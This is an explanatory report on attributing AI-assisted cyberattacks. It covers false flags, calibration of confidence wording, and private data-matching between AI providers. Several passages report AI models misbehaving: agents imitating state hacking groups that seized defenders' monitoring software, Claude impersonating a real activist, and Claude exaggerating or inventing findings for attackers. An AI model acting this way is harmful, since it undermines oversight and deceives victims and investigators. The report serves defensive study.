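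Attackers planted misleading evidence long before they had language models. In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Within days, different research teams had blamed Russia, China and North Korea, according to Al Bawaba's *How Infamous OlympicDestroyer Malware Was Designed to Confuse Cybersecurity Community*.

The security firm Kaspersky at first suspected that Lazarus, the North Korean group, was behind the Olympic Destroyer malware. The part of the malware that erased files worked much like an older program from Bluenoroff, a Lazarus subgroup, but Kaspersky called this "no more than a weak link" on its research site, Securelist. The stronger clue was that Olympic Destroyer's "Rich header", a hidden record of the tools used to build a Windows program, was identical to one in Bluenoroff's malware.

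However, the attackers' motives and their methods at a site in South Korea did not fit Lazarus, so researchers looked again. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* explains that a manual check found that the header did not match the code it was supposed to describe. Securelist concluded that someone had deliberately copied the header from Bluenoroff. CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary from a NATO-affiliated research centre, records that the British government attributed the attack to Russia in October 2020.

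AI has made it easier to imitate a group's methods. Balassone and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 instructions based on the public ATT&CK profiles of five state-backed groups, then ran 20 attacks on two simulated networks, each with an AI defender. All ten attacks on the company network succeeded, and the match between the agents' techniques and the official profiles in those runs was 55–80%. The ten attacks on a better-separated military network made little progress and looked mostly generic.

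The imitation had gaps. Every attack began with the same scanning and password guessing, whichever group the model was imitating. In eight of the ten company attacks, the agents took over the defenders' own monitoring software, which was not in any of the profiles. None of the runs used the groups' custom malware or encrypted communications. One agent sent phishing emails on the military network, but no run gained access through phishing. The overlap also doesn't show that analysts would have been fooled, because many groups share techniques and a run could match several profiles at once.

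AI can also copy a person's writing. Anthropic found an operation, linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK, in which Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then held live conversations with his contacts in his style. The operation aimed to deceive the contacts, not investigators, but the same method could produce false evidence of who wrote something.

Public cases of attackers using AI to frame another hacking group are hard to find. The evidence so far suggests that AI makes it easier to copy anything public, such as a list of techniques or someone's posts. It is less clear whether AI helps attackers make all the false clues in an operation consistent, which the attackers behind Olympic Destroyer failed to do.

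### Identifying the author of AI-assisted work

Several recent experiments have tested how much of an author's style survives AI rewriting. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) trained a program to recognise people by their writing, then had a small language model rewrite new messages by the same people to sound clearer and more professional. The program had to choose the author of each rewritten message from a fixed list.

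| Writing | Authors | Correct by guessing | Correct on originals | Correct after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 50 | 2% | 81.5% | 15% |
| Work emails | 20 | 5% | 71.3% | 18.8% |
| News articles | 25 | 4% | 71% | 70% |

Commercial models caused similar losses for blogs and emails, and asking the model to preserve the author's voice did not prevent most of the loss. Correcting only spelling and grammar caused a much smaller loss. In a test with 20 bloggers, eight original posts were enough to identify everyone, but accuracy on rewritten posts levelled off at about 50% however many posts the program was given.

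Accuracy on the news articles barely fell because each journalist covered a particular subject, which rewriting did not change. An attacker's choice of targets should likewise remain a clue when the attacker uses AI, though unrelated groups often share targets. Accuracy on blogs and emails was also well above guessing, so style is still weak evidence after rewriting. It would be weaker in practice than the table suggests, because the true author was always on the list, while an investigator may be dealing with someone new.

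Similar limits apply to code. Pordanesh and Tan (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could disguise a programmer's style from a classifier. They found it difficult to keep the altered programs working, but those models are now several generations old. *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (2026) describes checks that compare a code change with its supposed author's earlier work. These checks protect accounts without a stable history less well, and a newly banned account may have no history at all. The study's data may include AI-assisted code, which makes the results harder to interpret.

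*I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) explores how code style may reveal which model wrote a program. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) applies the idea to code from 20 models and lists attributing malware to particular attackers as future work. Knowing the model could tell an investigator which provider to ask, but it would not identify the actor, because thousands of unrelated people use the same model. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewriting a text can weaken its link to the model that produced it, so a method that is accurate on unaltered text may fail on rewritten text.

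Records of how someone worked may help identify them better than the finished product does. Horváth (2026), in *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education*, tried to identify students from their coursework. Finished code alone identified the right student 9.4% of the time. Adding the history of the work, such as when students saved changes and how much they changed, raised this to 23.3%. For contest programmers, who often reuse their own templates, finished code alone identified the right person 93.8% of the time.

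Horváth also tested whether a program could tell pairs of submissions by one student from pairs by two. The program gave the same-student pair the higher score about 56% of the time when it used finished code, barely better than chance, and about 75% of the time when it used the work history. Providers have a comparable history of each user's requests and revisions. But Horváth did not study AI assistance or deliberate imitation, and even the better method usually identified the wrong student.

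### What still separates actors

The ratings below are rough judgements based on these cases and experiments. They apply only if the attackers used AI and an investigator can see the evidence. To see prompts, drafts and uploaded files, an investigator usually has to work at the AI provider.

| Evidence | How well it separates actors now | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Skill and scale | Poorly | One person with AI agents can do work that used to take a team |
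| Language errors in messages | Poorly | Models translate fluently and correct mistakes |
| Writing style | Poorly after heavy rewriting | Accuracy on blogs fell from 81.5% to 15%, and models can imitate a chosen person |
| Code style | Poorly | It may identify the model instead of the person |
| Techniques | Poorly alone | Attackers share public frameworks, and AI agents can follow a published profile |
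| Custom malware | Moderately, for a short time | AI makes it quick to replace, though no run in the imitation experiment reproduced a group's own malware |
| Targets and aims | Moderately | They survive rewriting, but unrelated groups share them |
| Account, payment and IP address | Well or very badly | They may belong to the attacker, a reseller or the victim of a stolen key |
| Servers and domains | Well, until the attacker replaces them | They can connect attacks run on different people's keys |
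| Language of prompts | Moderately | It can contradict a cover story, but millions of people share a language |
| Working hours | Moderately for people, poorly for automated agents | Agents keep working while their owners sleep, and many places share a time zone |
| Drafts that match later posts or attacks | Very well for linking activity | Coincidence is unlikely, but the match may not identify a person |
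| Uploaded work reports and remarks about a job | Very well if other evidence confirms them | They can name an employer, but users can lie or exaggerate |

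## Whether stated confidence can be trusted

Investigators have to tell readers how sure they are of an attribution. Phrases like "high confidence" or "consistent with" are useful only if readers know what they mean and how often attributions worded that way turn out to be right.

### Probability and confidence

The probability of a claim is different from confidence in the evidence behind it. Suppose two analysts each estimate a 70% chance that two reports concern the same actor. One has compared both companies' server logs, and the other has read two news articles. The second analyst should have less confidence in the estimate, because a single new document could easily move it to 30% or 95%.

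*ICD 203, Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for US intelligence agencies, gives analysts two sets of phrases for probability and discourages them from mixing the sets.

| Phrase | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
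| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence depends on the amount and quality of the source material, the reasoning, and how well the analysts understand the topic. ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability phrase in the same sentence, since readers could confuse them. It also expects analysts to consider other explanations, name evidence that would change their judgement, and explain any change from an earlier judgement.

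The standard does not define low, moderate or high confidence. Most agencies used these three levels but disagreed about the criteria, according to a 2019 paper that ODNI released in 2024 (National Intelligence University, 2024). All looked mainly at the quality of the sources, while some also considered the number of assumptions or the risk of deception. Many analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

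The paper also shows that probability and confidence aren't fully separate. In its example, an analyst writes that one country will "almost certainly" invade another and then expresses low confidence in that judgement, which makes little sense because weak evidence can't justify near certainty. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried giving each judgement a percentage for its probability and a letter for confidence in the sources, but ended the trial.

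### How readers interpret the words

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American military planners thought the plan had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", and he took this to mean that the odds were good.

A published table of definitions may not prevent such misunderstandings, because readers often ignore it. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) therefore tested four ways of presenting the ICD 203 phrases to 924 people. One put the range in brackets directly after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

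*On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* reports a later experiment in which 1,202 people read a hypothetical intelligence assessment based on a similar NATO standard. Their interpretations matched the standard significantly better when the assessment included numerical ranges, with or without probability phrases, than when it used phrases alone. This is good evidence for printing the numbers in misuse reports, whose readers are even less likely than intelligence officials to know the official definitions.

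### Scores for sources and evidence

Some security vendors rate each piece of evidence before they reach an overall judgement. They use the Admiralty scale, a military intelligence system that grades the source with a letter and the information with a number.

| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable | 1 | Confirmed by independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
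| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability unknown | 6 | No basis for a judgement |

Unit 42 built the scale into the attribution framework it published in 2025. Its analysts give records from the company's own sensors an A by default. They give an IP address a 4, because an address can host many unrelated services and can quickly pass to a new user. They can give it a better score if, for example, they find the address written into malware that is contacting it during an investigation. They give evidence rated A2 much more weight than evidence rated C3.

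The framework has three levels, each of which requires more evidence:

- **Activity cluster:** Analysts usually need at least two related events, such as a phishing email at one bank and an infection at another that involve the same file. They must write down why they think the connection is more than a coincidence.
- **Temporary threat group:** Analysts normally observe the activity for at least six months, to avoid combining unrelated attacks. They compare details such as commands and tool settings as well as general techniques. A major incident that produces a lot of evidence can shorten the wait.
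- **Named threat actor:** Analysts need high confidence and strong evidence from several reliable sources. The evidence must cover the adversary, its infrastructure, its capabilities and its victims.

A review board with members from several research teams checks the findings before a promotion. These rules make it harder for one analyst to create a new actor alone, and they give colleagues a record they can challenge.

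The scores aren't probabilities, and no formula can convert them without more data. They mostly measure whether a piece of information is true, not how well it separates one actor from another. For example, a victim's logs might prove that an attacker used PentAGI, and that finding would deserve an A1. But because anyone can download PentAGI, the likelihood ratio would still be close to 1, and the finding would barely change a match probability.

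The order of the scores is also misleading, because F and 6 mean that nobody can judge the evidence. A formula that ranked them as the worst scores would treat missing knowledge as evidence that a claim is false. Information also gets a better number if it agrees with other reports, so adding up the scores of agreeing reports could count the same evidence twice.

The *Threat Attribution Framework* from TrendAI, a business unit of Trend Micro, converts the scores into numerical weights. It gives an IP address a fixed score of D4 and a custom malware loader A2. Unit 42's defaults would give A4 to an IP address recorded by the company's own sensors, so two firms can score the same observation differently. TrendAI also requires its analysts to build the strongest alternative explanation and rule it out with evidence before they raise their confidence. This requirement probably protects against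 mistakes better than the weights do, since the weights wouldn't be probabilities unless TrendAI had checked them against known cases.

A stated confidence level also doesn't show what a company left out. In February 2026 Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 reported on a group it calls TGR-STA-1030. According to SecurityWeek's *Cyberspy Group Hacked Governments and Critical Infrastructure in 37 Countries*, Unit 42 had high confidence that this was a state group operating from Asia, but did not name a country. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a story carried by Claims Journal (2026), that a draft had connected the hackers to Beijing. They said the company removed this because it feared retaliation against itself or its clients. China had recently banned software from about 15 American and Israeli security firms, including Palo Alto Networks.

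If the sources are right, the published statement may have been accurate, but a reader could have wrongly concluded that the evidence did not point to any one country.

### OpenAI's Korean-language case

In October 2025 OpenAI described a cluster of banned ChatGPT accounts whose operators wrote in Korean. They worked on malware, password theft and phishing emails, many about cryptocurrency. Their activity overlapped with activity described in a report by the security firm Trellix on attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions, and their working hours were consistent with the time zones UTC+8 and UTC+9.

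OpenAI wrote that all this was consistent with what the security community knows about North Korean actors, but that it was "not able to independently make an attribution". The caution seems justified, since South Koreans also speak Korean and live in UTC+9, and the language and hours therefore do little to distinguish the two countries. The overlap with Trellix's report is better evidence, but OpenAI found no sign that its models had generated the malware used in those attacks.

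Readers can tell from the wording that the evidence suggested a North Korean actor and that OpenAI could not confirm the attribution, but not whether OpenAI thought such an actor was slightly more likely than not or almost certain. "Likely (55–80%)", for example, would have shown how confident OpenAI was without claiming that it had confirmed the attribution.

### GTG-1002 and its critics

A month later Anthropic was much firmer about GTG-1002, the group that used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic's full report calls the group Chinese state-sponsored but gives no confidence level or evidence for that judgement. In a shorter companion post, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI as Cyberattacker*, Anthropic makes the same assessment "with high confidence".

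Critics objected that they couldn't check this. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise (IOCs). The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who said Anthropic had not given defenders "a single IOC or attribution hint". University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* similarly says that the best incident reports usually include such details. With indicators, other companies could have searched their own records for the same servers or files, though this would not have proved who was responsible.

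According to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson also objected, saying he was not familiar with the report but criticising "accusations made without evidence".

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored actors, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from 9am to 6pm, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose. Anthropic had shared indicators with organisations that have information-sharing agreements with it,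 but did not want to publish them.

The case for a link to China is reasonable, though its parts differ in strength. Office hours and free weekends fit most employers in the region, and the holiday is only somewhat more specific. The overlapping infrastructure could be strong evidence of state sponsorship, but outsiders can't tell whether Klein meant a server that only one group had used or a hosting company with thousands of customers.

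Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group would have good reason to use a private model instead of one whose American owner could catch it. She suggested the hackers may have wanted to be seen. A criminal or contractor might also care less about exposure than a state group would. Anthropic's report doesn't discuss such alternatives, although ICD 203 would require it to.

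The attribution changed as others repeated it. In *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, heise online wrote that the Chinese government had "highly likely" funded the group, replacing a confidence level with a probability and sponsorship with funding. The AI Incident Database, whose reports on the incident include Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), calls GTG-1002 "Chinese State-Linked", which is looser than "state-sponsored".

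Anthropic's wording also changed in its September 2026 report, which described the November case as "a suspected state-sponsored campaign". This may only be loose phrasing in a summary, but readers can't tell whether the company had become less sure. The report did include indicators for several newer cases, which partly addresses the earlier criticism.

### How to score attributions

The best test of an organisation's stated confidence is to compare its past claims with what turned out to be true. An organisation that makes ten claims at 80% confidence is well calibrated if eight are right. If only five are right, readers have less reason to trust its next claim at 80%.

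The Brier score measures accuracy in a single number. For each claim, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Square the differences and average them. For ten claims at 80%, eight of them right, the score is:

(8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) ÷ 10 = 0.16

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. An analyst who always says 50% gets 0.25. The table compares four analysts who judge the same ten claims, eight of which are true.

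| Probabilities given | Brier score | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 80% for all ten | 0.16 | Calibrated |
| 99% for all ten | 0.196 | Overconfident |
| 60% for all ten | 0.20 | Underconfident |
| 90% for the eight true claims, 20% for the two false ones | 0.016 | Slightly underconfident |

The last analyst is by far the most useful, even though the first is better calibrated. An analyst who gives every claim the same probability can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide which claims to act on.

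Claims must be specific enough to score. "GTG-1002 is a Chinese state-sponsored group" contains at least two claims, that the group is Chinese and that a state sponsors it, and the first could be right while the second is wrong. "Consistent with public reporting" is even harder to score, because it could remain true even if the suspected actor turned out to be innocent.

### How accurate intelligence analysts have been

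Some evidence suggests that intelligence analysts can judge their own uncertainty well. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a probability from 0 to 10 out of 10, and experts later determined what had happened.

The analysts were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. Giving every event the same probability, equal to how often the events happened overall, would have scored 0.24. When the analysts were miscalibrated, they were usually too cautious, especially on hard or important questions. Mandel and Barnes made the forecasts more extreme, for instance by changing 75% to 90%, which reduced the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency from 12.7 to 4.6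 percentage points.

About 20% of the numerical forecasts had ambiguous outcomes, so the main analysis left them out. Including them with partial scores raised the Brier score only to 0.090. Another group of forecasts used words such as "could" that were too vague to convert to probabilities. Counting those as 50% raised the score to 0.097.

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, worried about comparing these results with earlier studies in which experts did much worse, because the questions may have been easier this time. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, collected 3,622 forecasts and could convert the wording of 2,013 into numbers. These were also well calibrated but underconfident, and the study found no support for easy topics being the main reason for the good calibration.

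The results may not apply to attribution. The Canadian analysts made predictions that experts could usually check within about a year. An analyst who attributes an attack may never find out who did it, and an adversary may have planted some of the evidence. Most intelligence organisations don't even track the accuracy of their forecasts, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021).

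### Confidence from language models

Investigators also use language models to analyse evidence, and Anthropic's team used Claude extensively on the GTG-1002 data. Claude had sometimes exaggerated or made up the findings it reported to the attackers in that case, so investigators who use it need to check its conclusions too.

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three models on 350 threat reports averaging about 3,000 words. Many earlier tests had used single sentences or paragraphs. The models had to find the responsible group, the start of the campaign, the software flaws and the method of attack. GPT-4o named the right group 87% of the time, and the models from Google and Mistral did so 89% of the time.

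Mezzi and colleagues could test calibration only for GPT-4o, because it was the only one of the three models that provided a probability for each word of its answer. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 16 percentage points for group names. Further training on similar reports lowered its accuracy to 68% and widened the gap to 25 points. When asked for a group's country given the group's name and description, the model was right about 70% of the time, with a gap of 19 points.

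Those models are now old, but newer ones have a similar problem. In 2026, *From Unreliable to Usable* tested two low-cost Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol on the same collection of reports. When asked how sure they were, the low-cost models reported average confidence of 80% to more than 90%, but only 5–32% of their answers were correct. GPT-6.1-Sol showed the same pattern.

Strict scoring explains part of this gap. The answer key listed only the main actors, flaws and techniques, while the models often listed everything a report mentioned. About 66% of the errors were these background mentions, and only about 1% had no support in the text. But background mentions can cause serious attribution errors. The first report on the hotel Wi-Fi attacks mentioned APT28 only as a comparison, so a model that named it as the culprit would have made a false merge.

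A model's consistency when asked the same question five times was a better sign that its answer was right than its stated confidence. For one model, 50% of the actor names it gave most consistently were right, compared with 32% of all its actor names. Consistency helps editors choose what to check first, but it doesn't replace checking. When the study inserted a one-sentence false attribution into a report, the models changed at least 95% of the confident judgements it tested.

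These studies tested whether models can read an attribution someone else has made, which is easier than working one out from evidence. Existing tests of attribution give little information about confidence. According to *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), benchmarks such as CTIBench typically count exact matches with a list of accepted answers or use a similar accuracy measure. A model that is wrong at 99% confidence therefore scores the same as one that is wrong at 51%, whereas a Brier score would penalize the first more heavily.

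### Few attributions are ever settled

All these scores require knowing the correct answer, and for most attributions it is never confirmed. Governments rarely admit to hacking, and suspects often stay in countries that won't extradite them. Analysts can use several substitutes for a confirmed answer, but each is biased in its own way.

A guilty plea supported by seized devices is probably the best evidence for testing an attribution. An indictment is weaker because it is only an accusation, although prosecutors may have evidence that companies lack. An indictment may also rely on the vendor report being tested, in which case their agreement proves little. Both are more useful for testing attributions to criminals who get caught than to intelligence officers who never leave their own country.

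Leaked documents can name staff, targets and tools that investigators had never seen, which makes them a more independent test. But someone may have forged them or chosen which ones to release, and employees exaggerate in reports to their managers. We also learn more from leaks about contractors with careless or unhappy staff than about well-run agencies.

Companies can also check whether they later merged two clusters they had suspected were linked. Unit 42 published its research on the Bookworm malware in 2015, connected that activity to the group Stately Taurus in 2023 and completed the link in 2025. It had found that systems used by a variant of the malware overlapped with the group's infrastructure. Analysts scoring the original suspicion in 2020 would have had to leave it unresolved.

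A merger is weaker evidence than a plea or a leak because it is another judgement, often by the same company and partly from the same data. It also settles only the links that the company comes to accept. Suppose a company publishes 20 links at 80% confidence, then merges 12 of the pairs and leaves eight open. If it scored only the merged pairs, its links would appear 100% accurate. Even if all 12 mergers are correct, the accuracy of all 20 links could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. The company should report how many links remain open, and should look as hard for evidence against old links as for evidence supporting them.

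Luck also matters more when few claims have been settled. An organisation whose claims are right only 60% of the time has about a one in six chance of getting at least eight out of ten right. Even with 100 settled claims, a score of 80% would have an uncertainty range of about 72–88%. Few companies are likely to have that many independently settled attributions, so they may need to pool their results or test analysts on accounts whose owner is known from evidence the analysts can't see.

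Analysts could also attach short-term predictions to an attribution. An analyst who links two clusters might give a 70% chance that one will use a server from the other within six months. The result would provide quick feedback on whether the analyst's probabilities deserve trust, though it wouldn't settle who the actor is.

### A model statement for a link between two companies' names

A published link should cover one claim at a stated level and give the claim's probability separately from confidence in the evidence. The example below shows what an outside analyst might write about the hotel Wi-Fi case from public reports in December 2026. The probability is illustrative, not calculated.

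| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim and level | The operators Anthropic calls GTG-20006 include those Microsoft calls Storm-2945. This links two activity clusters and does not identify a state or employer. |
| Probability | Very likely (80–95%), with a best estimate of 90%. |
| Basis | Both companies describe DNS tampering on hotel Wi-Fi, malware that blocks security updates and a component with a "Cloud Sync" name. |
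| Confidence in the basis | Moderate. The companies have not said whether the malware is the same. |
| Independence of sources | Anthropic helped with Microsoft's investigation. The reports count as one source until the companies say who made each observation. |
| What would raise the probability | The same file or a privately controlled server in both companies' own records. |
| What would lower it | Evidence that a supplier sold the tools to several groups, or that separate teams attacked different hotels. |

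The 90% doesn't apply to broader claims. Suppose that, if the 90% claim is right, there is an 80% chance that Storm-2945 belongs to Midnight Blizzard and, if that is also right, a 95% chance that Midnight Blizzard belongs to the SVR. The chance that all three links hold is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 68%. It would then be right to say that the SVR was "likely" behind the Claude accounts, but "very likely" would overstate the evidence.

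The analyst should date the statement and keep the old version after any revision. If the analyst originally stated 90% confidence in a link, that estimate gets a Brier score of 0.01 if the link proves right and 0.81 if it proves wrong. Replacing the old figure once the answer is known would make the analyst's record look better than it was.

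## What providers can share to test a match

Only Anthropic and Microsoft can check whether GTG-20006 and Storm-2945 used the same server or file, because they hold the records. AI providers have occasionally compared information this way, and the best-known case involves an influence operation.

### The actor behind "A2Z"

Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed it had disrupted the same actor Anthropic had recently described. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI made the slightly weaker claim that the operation Anthropic exposed "was linked to the same actor that we disrupted as operation 'A2Z'".

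OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024) describes about 150 accounts on X and Facebook that posted short AI-written comments in many languages. Many comments praised the government of Azerbaijan, and one cluster promoted the United Arab Emirates as a safe place to invest. OpenAI thought the wide range of topics might mean a company was running the accounts commercially. If so, "the same actor" could mean the same company working for different clients.

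OpenAI made the match itself and credited Anthropic's "timely and detailed reporting" for it. OpenAI didn't say what matched, so outsiders can't judge how strong the link is. It could have been social media accounts, wording or something in OpenAI's own customer records.

The actor may have switched from one company's tools to the other's, although Axios took the match to suggest that it was using both. OpenAI cut off A2Z in early June 2024. Some of the social media accounts resumed posting in late August, and a few of their new posts looked AI-generated but had not come from OpenAI's models. That fits a move to another provider, though it doesn't show which one.

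In another case, a second company checked its own records. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes Iranian users who used ChatGPT to write articles for five websites and comments for fake personas on X and Instagram. Microsoft had already reported some of the websites under the name Storm-2035. After OpenAI shared its findings, Meta, which owns Instagram, confirmed that the Instagram account was linked to an Iranian network. OpenAI could trace the comments to ChatGPT, while Meta presumably had evidence about who ran the Instagram account.

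### Why the best evidence stays private

The records most likely to confirm or rule out a match are registration details, payments, prompts and uploaded files, which are all customer data. European law treats email addresses, and usually IP addresses, as personal data, so a provider needs a legal basis to share them. Preventing fraud or protecting a network can be a legal basis, but the provider may share only what that purpose requires. Contracts with business customers may add confidentiality terms, and a court order can forbid a provider to mention an investigation.

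Companies also have their own reasons to withhold information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. The Forum, an industry non-profit, adds that companies will share less if taking part can require them to report to a regulator.

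These obstacles are much smaller for some kinds of evidence. A malware file or an attacker's domain usually reveals little about ordinary customers, so companies can often exchange it directly, but they need more careful methods for account details.

### Selected indicators and hashed lists

The simplest method is for one provider to send another a short list of indicators from a single case. The recipient searches its own records and reports any matches. The sender doesn't have to reveal its other customers, but the recipient learns whom the sender is investigating. The search also can't match anything the sender left off the list.

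Providers can hide the addresses on the list by hashing each one. Hashing works on text as well as files, and the same text always produces the same fingerprint. Even a small difference changes the whole fingerprint, so the providers first agree on a format, such as lower-case letters without spaces. Each provider then hashes its addresses, and they compare the results.

This works well for malware, because nobody can guess the contents of an unknown file. It protects email and IP addresses poorly, because a recipient can hash likely addresses and see which ones match. IPv4, the older and still common form of IP, has about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and one good graphics card can hash them all in about a second. Combining 5,000 first names, 50,000 surnames and 100 two-digit numbers at one popular mail service gives 25 billion email addresses, which the same card could hash in a few seconds.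 A recipient can also hash addresses from old data leaks.

The companies can add a secret key before hashing, which stops outsiders from testing guesses. But both companies know the key, so either can still test guesses against the other's list. They could instead send the keyed hashes to a neutral organisation that doesn't have the key and let it find the matches. That protects the lists unless the organisation cooperates with one of the companies.

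### Private set intersection

Private set intersection lets two companies find the items their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. In one common version, each company has a secret number that it never shares:

1. Both companies use the same public rule to turn each address into a number.
2. Each company masks its numbers with its own secret and sends them to the other.
3. Each company masks the numbers it receives with its own secret too.
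4. The companies compare the numbers that now carry both masks.

The order of the masks doesn't affect the result, so an address on both lists ends up as the same number.

Suppose providers A and B each have three suspicious accounts. A's secret number is 3 and B's is 5. To mask a number, a provider raises it to the power of the provider's secret number, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. A masks the number 3 by calculating 3³ = 27, which leaves a remainder of 4. B then masks that 4 by calculating 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves 12.

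| Provider | Address | Starting number | After the provider's own mask | After both masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | kite77@example.com | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| A | rosa@example.com | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| A | omar@example.com | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| B | kite77@example.com | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| B | rosa@example.com | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| B | ivan@example.com | 9 | 8 | 6 |

Only the last column can be compared. The numbers 12 and 8 appear for both providers, so both have accounts for kite77 and Rosa. B returns A's numbers in their original order, so A knows which address each one belongs to, but B shuffles its own numbers. A therefore learns that B has a third address but not that it is Ivan's. Anyone could break masks this small by trying every secret, so real systems use numbers far too large for that.

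A can no longer test billions of guesses on its own computers, because each guess needs B's mask. But the method doesn't check whether an address belongs on a list, so A could add a journalist's address and find out whether that person has an account at B. To prevent this, the companies could limit the size of each list, require a case number for every entry and let an auditor inspect a sample.

### What a match reveals about an innocent user

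Suppose kite77 is an attacker, but Rosa is a customer whose API keys for both providers were stolen. The two matches look identical. Each provider now knows that Rosa has an account with the other and that the other suspects her too. An investigator could easily take this as confirmation, although the same thief caused both suspicions.

The choice of lists matters more than the encryption. If B had entered all its customers instead of its suspicious accounts, a match would show only that someone A suspects also uses B. Comparing two complete customer lists would be much worse, even with private set intersection working as designed. If 20 million people use both services and 2,000 of them are abusing both, 99.99% of the matches would concern people who had done nothing wrong.

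As in the earlier linkage calculation, an email match can be strong evidence, but finding no match proves little. Providers could also compare phone numbers, payment cards or the domains that an actor's malware contacts. In the hotel Wi-Fi case, the obvious first step is to compare file hashes of the two companies' "Cloud Sync" programs. If the hashes differ, the programs could still be versions of the same malware, so analysts would have to compare the code.

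### Names with different spellings

Ordinary hashing and private set intersection miss near matches. "jackpoterz" and "jackpotterz" differ by one letter but have completely different hashes. Researchers who link medical records sometimes address this by splitting each name into overlapping pairs of letters, such as "ja", "ac" and "ck". They use hash functions to assign each pair to several positions in a long row of zeros, then change the zeros at those positions to ones. Similar names share many pairs, so their rows have many ones in the same places.

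The first spelling has nine pairs and the second has ten, and they share nine. A common measure of similarity is twice the number of shared pairs divided by the total number of pairs in both spellings. Here that gives 18/19, or about 0.95. Comparing the encoded rows gives roughly the same score.

"kite77" and "kite78" also score 0.8, but they may well belong to different people. The method suits names of people and organisations better than email addresses, where changing one character usually means a different mailbox. Someone with a list of likely names can also sometimes work out which name a row contains, because common names and letter pairs leave recognisable patterns. A secret key and a neutral matching organisation reduce that risk.

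### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information, and the pilot has included those four companies, Amazon and Meta. They can exchange:

- flaws in AI models, such as ways around their safeguards
- threats, including possible threat actors and technical indicators
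- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

The Forum lists "threat actor profiling" as a permitted use if it is only for safety and security, so members could in principle use the agreement to test whether two labels refer to one actor. But the Forum defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to AI models or manipulate them. A2Z used a model to write political comments, which doesn't clearly fit that definition or either of the other categories. Many of the scammers and propagandists that providers ban may also fall outside the agreement.

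Little is public about the results. In February 2026, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* said that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks, but gave no cases or figures. A few months earlier, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had called the details of the agreement's implementation and use "unclear".

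Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers to improve its own model. The companies have both commercial and security reasons to stop this, so their cooperation doesn't show that they would share as much about a fraud ring. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier AI companies and is exploring exchanges with governments.

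### Sharing centres and bilateral exchange

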